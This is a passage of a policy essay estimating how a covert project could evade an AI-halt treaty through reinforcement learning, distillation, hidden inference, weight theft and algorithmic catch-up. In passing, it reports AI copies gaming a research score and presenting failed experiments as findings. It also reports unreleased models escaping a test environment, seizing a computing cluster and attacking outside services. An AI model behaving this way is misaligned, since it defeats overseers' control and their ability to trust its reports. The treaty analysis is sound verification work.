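Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports steady gains from RL on a much larger model, including on tasks not used in training. On the training tasks, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, so each doubling of steps added about the same improvement. Meta published no compute figures with these curves, and a company announcing a product has reason to choose flattering curves. The results are consistent with those of Khatri and colleagues, because the middle of an S-curve looks much like a straight line on a logarithmic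 scale.

### Why more chips may not be enough

Ord is more pessimistic about the returns to RL. In OpenAI's published chart for o1, 100 times as much RL raised the score on a maths competition from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model think 100 times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%. If RL kept raising the score at the same rate, matching the gain from longer thinking would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, that the chart has few data points, and that better methods have since steepened the curve. It agrees that much of the benefit comes from models learning to use longer reasoning, which takes more compute each time the model runs.

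One reason to expect RL to be inefficient is that a model learns something from every token in pretraining, whereas an RL attempt thousands of tokens long may produce only a single pass or fail. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1 million.

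Poor returns matter less to a project that starts with little RL compute. A hundred times as much RL as R1-Zero received would take 10 million chip-hours, or six weeks on 10,000 H100e. But a project that already used as much compute for RL as a frontier model uses for pretraining would not have enough chips to increase it another hundredfold.

Results also depend heavily on the starting model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles, varying the compute for each stage. Models with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL and improved faster, while weakly pretrained ones gained little. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in maths. For a fixed total compute budget, the researchers' formula puts the best share for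 RL at about 20% for a chess model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. A covert project that downloads a pretrained model can spend all its training compute on RL, but it is limited to the starting models it can obtain.

Researchers disagree about whether RL creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Cheng and colleagues most often found that, after RL, their models solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which suggests that RL had narrowed the range of approaches. But on a planning task where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the original couldn't find it.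 The distinction may not matter much for a treaty, because raising a model's success rate on a dangerous task from one in a thousand to one in two would turn a minor concern into a serious problem, even if RL created no new ability.

Training a model in one field doesn't reliably improve it in others. Cheng and colleagues gave the same maths training to a Qwen and a Gemma model, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. A project could accept that if it wanted only a narrow skill, but to train a general AI researcher it would need a much wider range of tasks.

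Those tasks are scarce. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that a good training task must be repeatable as well as checkable. Thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same programming task on identical copies of the software, but they can't all practise buying things on Amazon, because Amazon would block them. Developers build imitation websites instead, which takes a lot of labour. *The data black hole at the center of AI* adds that each skill needs at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and scoring guides, and that the companies that supply this work earn billions of dollars a year. A state could employ such experts secretly, but hiring them would be harder than finding electricity for another thousand chips.

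Scoring the model's attempts is a further constraint. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats the quality of the scores as something developers must devote compute to, alongside model size and the number of attempts. A program can check a sum with almost no compute. Judging a research plan takes another model, which uses more compute and can make errors that the model in training may learn to exploit. Maths and programming therefore look like the easiest fields for a covert project, and programming is also one of the most useful skills for building better AI.

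### Copying a stronger model by distillation

A project can avoid some of this work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model writes worked solutions and the weaker one learns to predict them, so the project doesn't need a long search for successful attempts.

Distillation can take very little compute. Cheng and colleagues also trained their models on 40,000 solutions from a larger Qwen model. If each solution had 10,000 tokens, training the 14-billion-parameter model this way took about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/200 of MIRI's reporting threshold. Even training on the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax allegedly took from Claude would take only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and a model that, like Kimi K2.5, uses 32 billion parameters per token. A FLOP limit low enough to cover such training would also cover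 much harmless work.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* suggests that distillation helps explain why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can collect a model's outputs through its public interface, but those outputs don't reveal the training settings or design improvements used to build the model.

The copy also tends to be worse than its test scores suggest. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, distillation caused broader forgetting than RL did. The Qwen student still improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, but the Gemma student, whose teacher came from a different family of models, got worse on every test outside maths. Cheng and colleagues argue that RL can strengthen any successful strategy the model already has, while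 distillation strengthens only those the teacher demonstrates.

Under a halt, distilling legal models could bring a covert project close to the legal frontier but probably not far beyond it, since the project would have no better model to imitate. Going further would take RL or new methods. Permitted inference might also supply data for forbidden RL, so inspectors could not assume that all declared inference was harmless.

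### How long hidden chips would need

The table shows how long RL would take for two starting models if it used 1%, 10% or 100% of the model's pretraining compute. The smaller model is DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger is a hypothetical model pretrained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run. A project would have to steal or secretly train a model that large unless a developer had published the weights of one. The times assume 10% utilisation.

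| Starting model and RL budget | RL FLOP | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | Over 10^23? | Over 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 1% | 3 × 10^22 | 8 hours | 50 minutes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, 10% | 3 × 10^23 | 3.5 days | 8 hours | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, 100% | 3 × 10^24 | 5 weeks | 3.5 days | Yes | Yes |
| Larger model, 1% | 5 × 10^24 | 2 months | 6 days | Yes | Yes |
| Larger model, 10% | 5 × 10^25 | 19 months | 2 months | Yes | Yes |
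| Larger model, 100% | 5 × 10^26 | 16 years | 19 months | Yes | Yes |

At 5% utilisation these times would double, and at 1% they would be ten times as long. Experiments would also add time. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues used at most a quarter of the chip-hours in their study, so a project that needed a similar amount of testing would take about four times as long.

For a narrow skill built on a public model of DeepSeek-V3's size, 10,000 H100e would be more than enough, and the project would probably run out of good tasks before it ran out of chips. Broadly improving a frontier model would take much more computing. With the allowance for experiments, 100,000 H100e would need about eight months for the 10% budget and more than six years for the 100% budget. If the starting model had taken 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train, roughly the size of the largest run at the end of 2026 if past growth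 continues, even a 1% budget would occupy 10,000 H100e for 19 months, not counting experiments.

### Which limits would cover these runs?

A limit on total training FLOP could count the original pretraining or only new training. If it counts pretraining, both starting models already exceed 10^24 FLOP, so any further training would be illegal. This rule is simple, but it would forbid even a hobbyist's tiny adjustment to a public model, which no inspectorate could prevent. If the limit counts only new training, 10^24 FLOP would allow the 1% and 10% runs on DeepSeek-V3, and the 10% run used more RL than R1-Zero did.

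Every run in the table except the smallest exceeds MIRI's 10^23 limit, and the smallest would still need approval. The limit is proportionally stricter for larger starting models, allowing RL worth 3.3% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute but only 0.02% of the larger model's. This seems sensible, since RL on a stronger model is more dangerous, but it also leaves less room for harmless adaptations of the best legal models.

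The limit still permits a substantial amount of RL. For a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, 10^23 FLOP would allow about 39 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, 24 times as many as Cheng and colleagues used. Sixteen H100s, the most allowed together without monitoring, would take two years to use that much computing at 10% utilisation. A much looser treaty would have an even greater need for a separate RL limit. If it banned only new training above 10^26 FLOP, five of the six runs in the table would be legal.

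In the definitions and training articles of their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues don't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. If each run counts separately, a developer could perform ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP and put nearly 10^24 into one model without exceeding the lower limit. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but a cumulative limit for each model would be clearer. Scher and colleagues also warn that a major advance in the use of fine-tuning or inference could endanger the whole agreement with little notice. After such an advance, a limit based on the RL methods of 2025 might be far too high.

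## How much hidden inference would it take?

A covert project might not need to train anything. If somebody has already built a model that can do dangerous work, whoever holds its weights can run thousands of copies on hidden chips, and a limit on training FLOP does not restrict this. The copies could break into another country's computer systems. They could also do AI research and find methods that let the next forbidden training run use much less compute.

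Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to begin before anyone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, or that can automate much of AI development. Once such a model exists, a treaty must control inference as well as training. Their draft treaty mostly restricts training, and they expect controls on inference to be more invasive. Inspectors would have to check what people use each model for, as well as what kind of work the chips are doing.

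The threat from hidden inference depends on how capable the best model is when the treaty is signed, who can get its weights, and how many copies the hidden chips can run. Under Plan A, the threat would also grow each time the parties raised the capability ceiling.

### From chips to workers

Call one running copy of a model, busy with its own task, an AI worker. Then

simultaneous AI workers = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker.

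Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that can be used to estimate how many tokens per second each H100e produces. The test replays recorded sessions of AI agents repairing public software, some of them 200 steps long, and measures how many agents a system can serve at once before they become too slow. For the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second per agent, NVIDIA reports 1.4 agents per chip on the H200, an H100 with more memory, and 57.5 on the much newer GB300. An H200 counts as one H100e and a GB300 as about 2.5, so each H100e produces roughly 42 tokens per second on the H200 and 690 on the GB300.

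| Hidden H100e | Workers at once, if the chips are H200s | Workers at once, if the chips are GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14,000 | 230,000 |
| 100,000 | 140,000 | 2.3 million |
| 500,000 | 700,000 | 11.5 million |

The gap between the columns is probably too wide, because Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 system themselves, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and warns that a specialist might get more out of them. The higher column is still plausible. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI generated about 19 trillion tokens a day on 480,000 H100e, or 460 tokens per second per H100e. Chips smuggled into China in 2024 would be closer to the first column, and chips that a government set aside in 2028 would be closer to the second.

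A project that needed faster workers would get far fewer of them than the table shows. In one system that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) measured, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. By the formula, the chip went from serving 236 workers to serving fewer than one. At low speeds, the tradeoff between speed and number of workers is closer to proportional. Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt on the GB300 at 20 tokens per second, compared with Nvidia's figure of 61,400 at 30, so workers a third slower were about 50% more numerous.

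H100e is also a poor unit for inference, as Nvidia's H20 shows. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two hidden stocks with the same H100e total could therefore support very different numbers of workers.

Unlike a large training run, this work suits scattered chips because the workers rarely need to exchange much data. Nine H200s, the most that MIRI's new memory limit allows in an unmonitored room, could run about a dozen workers. A thousand such rooms could run 12,600, and a fault or an inspection in one room would not stop the others.

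### Longer reasoning means fewer workers

An AI worker that generates 30 tokens per second around the clock produces 2.6 million tokens a day. How much human work that represents depends on how many tokens the model needs for each task. Epoch AI offers two ways to convert tokens into human work. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words per minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses the number of tokens a model needs to do the same work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so an eight-hour workday would correspond to 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

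The second measure is better for this purpose because it counts the tokens needed to finish the job. The next table uses it and adds a hypothetical row in which each task takes ten times as much reasoning again. In each cell, the lower number is for H200s and the higher is for GB300s.

| Tokens per human workday | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 45,000 to 750,000 | 450,000 to 7.5 million | 2.3 million to 37 million |
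| 8 million | 4,500 to 75,000 | 45,000 to 750,000 | 230,000 to 3.7 million |
| 80 million | 450 to 7,500 | 4,500 to 75,000 | 23,000 to 370,000 |

These are human workdays of output per calendar day, and only for tasks the model can do. Epoch AI combined both exchange rates to get 7 million workers for OpenAI's 480,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same computing by an estimate of the human brain's processing power would give only about 100,000. *Compute as People*, an older calculation by caseymilkweed, estimates that an H100 does an hour of expert work in about half an hour, so 10,000 chips would do the work of 60,000 experts. All of these figures are very uncertain, but even in the bottom row, a project with 100,000 chips has the output of several thousand people.

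Longer reasoning helps models most on hard problems. A covert project would presumably give the routine programming to many AI workers that each use little compute and let a few others reason for much longer, so the number of workers would be a poor measure of its research.

The same chips will also do more over time. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that drop comes from newer chips, which could not be added to a sealed hidden stock, but the project could still use smaller models and better software as they appeared.

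Leading researchers' actual use is a more concrete guide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. For a thousand researchers, that is about a thousand agents running continuously, which would take some 740 chips on the H200 figures. Estimates based on spending are higher. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's public prices, enough to rent 8 to 17 H100s at $1.50 to $3 an hour, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000. OpenAI's public prices include a margin and its models may be larger than DeepSeek's, so a thousand researchers probably need between 740 chips and the low tens of thousands. Ten thousand hidden H100e might therefore give a good-sized secret laboratory the AI assistance that OpenAI's researchers had in the summer of 2026.

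### How well AI does AI research

AI's strongest results so far at replacing researchers, rather than assisting them, are on tasks with a clear score. Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in which a weak model must teach a stronger one, and measured how much of the stronger model's potential the teaching recovered. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days, and that the nine copies reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. IFP cites this as a sign that models are acquiring research judgement. However, the copies had worked on models with at most 4 billion parameters, and when Anthropic applied the copies' best method to Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the improvement was not statistically significant. The copies also repeatedly tried to game the score.

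A similar limit appears when AI agents compete to train a small model quickly. The AI company Prime Intellect ran several 2026 models on such a task without internet access. The models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that have no score to optimize. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

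The reasons the agents fell short matter for a covert project because more chips would not obviously fix them. The agents tested promising hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the humans later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, made a second attempt at one of the questions and failed in nearly all the same ways.

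Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have favoured their own approach. The models were no longer the latest by the end of the year, but newer ones have not closed the gap. In November, Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that led its capability index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

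The developers' accounts are more favourable, though they describe people and models working together. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same account, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those few decisions could matter more than all the rest combined, and Anthropic also says that no AI can yet design its own successor without help.

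A treaty signed at the end of 2026 would probably still meet Scher and colleagues' condition on AI research, though without much margin. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to IFP, a simple forecast by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, is that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. A deal in 2029, as in the Plan A scenario, might come after an automated researcher already exists.

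### Many researchers, few experiments

Even if it does exist, and a covert project can run 100,000 excellent AI researchers, they would still have to test their ideas with experiments, which use the same chips. The largest disagreement about hidden inference is probably whether so many researchers could make rapid progress with so little computing for experiments.

Economists describe it with a production function. Let L be research labour and C the computing available for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. If the two matter equally at first, research output is

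Y = [½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace experiments. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually stops progress however many researchers there are. If it is 1 or above, more researchers always help. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. The table holds experimental computing fixed and adds labour.

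| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

The best-known attempt to measure σ for AI supports both sides. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated σ at about 2.6 when they counted all research computing alike, and at roughly zero when they counted how many experiments near the scale of the largest models each company could run. Data from four companies isn't enough to show which count is right. No company in those years had a thousand times its usual number of researchers, so the right-hand side of the table lies far outside the data under either estimate.

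The key question is whether small experiments predict large ones. If they do, clever researchers can test a thousand ideas on small models and scale up only the best. They can also find bugs before wasting a run and write code that makes each experiment use less compute. OpenAI says that its agents are particularly good at troubleshooting research systems, and some teams now get fewer requests for help from colleagues. But small experiments can mislead. The method that Anthropic's nine copies of Claude developed worked on small models but not on a large one.

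OpenAI calls computing a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its records show how scarce chips are. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and computing for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers almost immediately used the freed chips for other models, making up about 85% of the drop, whereas a laboratory with chips to spare would have left them idle.

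AI progress shows little sign yet of a large speed-up. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend. The lack of a clear acceleration is weak evidence against rapid progress, because agent time at OpenAI overtook human labour only in June. IFP thinks that even after full automation, AI might just keep improving at its present rate, or a lack of data might hold it back.

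Epoch AI doubts that AI will automate research before other jobs, according to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, an essay that replies to its argument. AI research needs long-term planning, good use of computers and a sense of which ideas are promising. Epoch AI thinks that by the time AI masters these, it will already be able to do many other remote jobs. If so, models able to run a covert research programme would already be common in offices, and inspectors would face an enormous volume of legal inference by capable models.

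The value of σ changes which hidden stocks matter. A project with 10,000 H100e that gave a tenth of them to inference could run between 1,400 and 23,000 workers. The other 9,000 would be about 2% of the research computing OpenAI had in 2025. This is a serious programme if labour substitutes easily for experiments, but otherwise the workers would spend most of their time waiting for results. With 500,000 H100e, the same split would leave 450,000 for experiments, about as much research computing as OpenAI had in 2025, and the project would be dangerous either way. The dispute over σ therefore matters most for a treaty likely to uncover large stocks but miss small ones.

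### Stealing the weights

All of this assumes the project has the model. The American and Chinese governments could each demand a copy from the leading developers on their own territory, or take one quietly. Everyone else would need a public model or a stolen one.

Stealing a trained model avoids the computing needed to train it. Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 would occupy 10,000 H100e for four years, but the finished weights can be copied as a file. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take a little over two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If a data centre limited its outgoing traffic to 1 MB per second, the copy would take 12 days and be easier to notice, but an employee could still carry the weights out on a drive.

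Weights also differ from chips because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The owner may never know about the theft, and returning the file would achieve nothing because the thief can keep a copy. A halt lasting decades would give thieves decades to try, and every monitored data centre that ran the best legal model would be another place to steal it from. Under Plan A, the weights would also become more valuable to steal, since the legal models of the mid-2030s would be able to do the work of the best human experts. Plan A also requires developers to publish their research, which would make a theft somewhat worse because the thief would know how to improve the stolen model.

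IFP recommends that American defence and intelligence agencies agree on security guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Events in July 2026 suggest that much work remains. Several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over a computing cluster inside the company and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. IFP does not describe any theft of weights, but if models that OpenAI was supposed to be containing could take over its machines, a foreign intelligence service with inside help might do at least as well.

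A treaty could reduce the danger by keeping the most capable models in fewer places and having both governments test the security of each. Deleting the most dangerous models would be safer still, but it would end their legal uses, and each government would have to trust that the other had kept no copy.

### Cyber operations and military planning

Hidden inference for AI research is dangerous only if the research succeeds, whereas a cyber operation just needs a model that is already good enough. Models have also become dangerous in cybersecurity sooner than in AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models as High in cybersecurity but none as High in AI self-improvement. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and moved work on it to more secure systems. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, it may already be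 too late for a treaty to deal with cyber operations by controlling training alone.

The computing involved is small. A thousand agents working at once would need about 700 H200s or 18 GB300s at the measured rates. If each had to think at ten times the speed, the number of chips might rise several hundredfold, but most of an operation is searching that slower agents could do. A firm or a criminal group could plausibly hide 700 H200s, and a verification scheme designed to detect thousands of chips running for months would not reliably find them. Experiments are also a much smaller obstacle, because an attacker can try an intrusion against a copy of the target's software and see at once whether it works.

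A government that ran an existing model on undeclared chips would mainly gain secrecy. Under the MIRI draft it could run the same model on its declared chips, and an inspector who checked only that the model was on the approved list would find nothing wrong. Undeclared chips would keep the prompts and results from any inspector who looked further. Such an operation could do great harm without bringing superintelligence any closer, so it would defeat a treaty meant to prevent dangerous uses of AI but not one meant only to delay more capable models.

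The computing needed for military planning is harder to estimate. A thousand AI planners would need no more chips than a thousand AI hackers, but there is no quick way to test whether a war plan works, and its quality depends on secret information that only the armed forces have. Governments would also have an ordinary reason to hide these chips, which is a bigger problem for a treaty. No general staff would want foreign inspectors to sample its war plans, even in a secure room with the results reduced to a yes or no. Unless the treaty gave military inference some protected status, with its own limit on chips, a country with no intention of building superintelligence might still hide several thousand of them. Inspectors who found those chips could not easily tell them from the beginnings of a covert research project.

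## How fast could a covert project advance?

A covert project can rarely add many chips, so it has to advance mainly by using its existing chips more efficiently. Better methods can come from its own researchers or from legal research that it copies. How quickly it gets them determines whether 500,000 hidden H100e threaten a treaty within five years or only after fifteen.

### A simple catch-up model

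Suppose that a covert project has G times less compute than the frontier had when the treaty began, and that methods improve by a factor a each year. After T years, each hidden chip does the work that a^T chips did at the start. The project matches the old frontier when a^T = G, which gives

T = ln G / ln a.

In the Plan A scenario, AI research is using about 100 million H100e when the treaty begins, so G is 200 for a hidden stock of 500,000. If methods improve threefold a year, close to the historical rate, the project catches up in 4.8 years. If methods instead take three years to improve threefold, a is 1.44 and catching up takes 14.5 years. A member of the MIRI team has guessed that progress would slow to about this rate if the 500 leading researchers stopped working on frontier AI.

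| G | Example | Years at 3-fold a year | Years at 1.44-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A covert project compared with one leading laboratory, on a planner's estimate | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 1 million hidden H100e compared with all research chips | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 500,000 hidden H100e | 4.8 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 hidden H100e | 6.3 | 18.9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 hidden H100e | 8.4 | 25.2 |

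Because the time the project needs depends on the logarithm of its hidden stock of chips, the size of that stock matters less than one might expect. If inspectors found 400,000 of the 500,000 chips, they would delay the project by a year and a half at the faster rate of progress in methods and by about four years at the slower one. Slowing that progress from the faster rate to the slower one would triple the time the project needs.

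*Introducing Plan A* describes a project with 1.5% of the world's chips, which the planners expect to need somewhat over a decade. G is 33 for this project, so the formula gives 3.2 years at the historical rate and 9.5 at the slower one. One reader calculated that the scenario's 500,000-chip project would reach superintelligence around 2044, 14 years after the treaty takes full effect, and asked why it would need so long for work that the legal laboratories had been about to finish in one year.

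A planner replied that compute drives progress and the project has very little of it. With the methods available at the start, 500,000 chips would take 200 years to do what 100 million chips do in one year. But if methods become a times as efficient each year, the work done after T years, measured in years at the initial efficiency, is (a^T − 1) / ln a. This reaches 200 after 4.9 years at the threefold rate and after 11.8 years at the slower one. On either way of counting, Plan A's figure is reasonable only if methods improve much more slowly than they have so far.

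The planners do seem to expect that. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one of them imagined a world that has dismantled its chip industry, where a covert project with 100,000 GPUs makes its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient between 2030 and 2040. Efficiency would then grow by a factor of 1.26 to 1.58 a year.

The model leaves out a good deal, including chip failures, which subtract from the gains in efficiency. If 10% of the stock fails each year, a 500,000-chip project needs six more months at the faster rate and nearly six more years at the slower one. If 20% fails each year, the project needs 37 years in total at the slower rate. On the other hand, a covert project could train for twelve months where a commercial laboratory would stop after three. If that reduced its effective disadvantage fourfold, it would save 1.3 years at the faster rate and 3.8 years at the slower one.

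The old frontier may also be the wrong target. A project that steals the best model's weights on the day of signing has already matched the frontier and only needs to go beyond it. If danger begins at seven times the effective compute behind that model, a project without the weights would need another 1.8 or 5.3 years after catching up.

Finally, the formula assumes steady progress, so it can't describe a sudden breakthrough. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader pointed out that a human brain may need only about 10^15 operations per second, roughly what one H100 performs, so 1.5 million hidden chips might run more than a million minds if somebody discovered how the brain learns. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a planner replied to a similar worry that new designs that work with far less than frontier compute seem to have been rare. That is a fair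 reason to give a breakthrough a low probability, but not to leave it out.

### How quickly have methods improved?

The usual source for the historical rate is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compares 230 models. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so methods improved by a factor of 2.8 a year. The largest single advance was the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all of today's language models use. Ho and colleagues estimated that it was worth a sevenfold increase in compute, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

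Several later figures are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and with the threefold estimate in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025). Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate 3.5-fold a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* is based on the cost of running a model, while the historical estimate is based on what it takes to train one.

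Other approaches give very different answers. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Eli's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports that most methods give 2.5 to 3.5, but makes an overall guess of 6.3. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which identifies the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far and measures how quickly that record falls.

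| Estimate | Improvement a year | What it measures | Years to a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Training, with data and model size fixed | 11.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | Training compute for equal performance, 2012 to 2023 | 5.1 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | Running costs, after removing cheaper hardware and competition | 4.8 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | Training compute for equal ability on software tasks | 4.2 |
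| Eli | 6.3 | An overall judgement | 2.9 |
| MIRI | 60 | The least training compute that reaches a given test score | 1.3 |

MIRI's estimate is so much higher partly because it measures catch-up by later developers, who can distil the leading models and know which approach worked. In the LessWrong discussion of the estimate, one participant thought 60-fold was too high but threefold was too low for catch-up, since estimates based on pretraining leave out distillation and post-training.

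Catch-up progress would end once a covert project matched the best legal model, and the lower estimates would then apply. So a project that starts well behind may close most of the gap quickly and then slow down sharply. The formula cannot show this change because it assumes a constant rate.

The estimates in the table are too uncertain to rely heavily on any single row. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that software progress cuts the training compute needed several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing one statistical assumption can change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a covert project would gain less from published research than the word "algorithmic" implies, though it could steal a good dataset whole.

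### Why the 13-fold fall in cost is a different quantity

The catch-up formula uses the amount of compute a developer needs to build a model. Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of AI performance is the wrong input because it tracks the money a user pays to run a finished model on a test. With that figure, the formula would show 500,000 hidden chips matching the old frontier in two years.

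The fall in price partly reflects newer chips, thinner profit margins and distillation, which requires somebody to have built the better model first. *The Price of Progress* finds that benchmark prices fall five- to tenfold a year, but that only a threefold improvement remains after limiting the comparison to open models, where margins are thin, and allowing for cheaper hardware.

The 13-fold figure can be broken down the same way. If methods improve threefold a year and chips deliver 1.3 times as much computing per dollar, costs fall fourfold. The remaining factor of about three would have to come from lower profit margins, distillation and software that serves many users at once. Some of these changes would help a covert project run more AI workers, but they would do little to help it train a better model.

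### Does progress itself need compute?

So far the model has assumed that the rate of improvement in methods doesn't depend on compute. If researchers need growing amounts of compute to find better methods, or to benefit from them, a treaty that limits chips also slows that improvement.

The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the historical gains by experiment. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer, raised it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying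 the separate gains. Adding published estimates for advances they didn't test still left the total gain below a factor of 100.

They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate that switching from the LSTM to the transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data (Chinchilla scaling) improved it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two advances make up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

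Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could mislead forecasters. If an old invention becomes more valuable each year because models keep growing, its gains over the method it replaced can look like a stream of new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues use the example of "mixture of experts" models, which are transformers that use only part of their network for each token. A series of ever larger ones would seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but would show no progress against ordinary transformers, because their advantage over those would stay constant at twofold.

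Gundlach and colleagues think methods may have improved just 20-fold in a decade, or about 1.35-fold a year, for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take almost 18 years, which is close to the slower assumption in the catch-up model.

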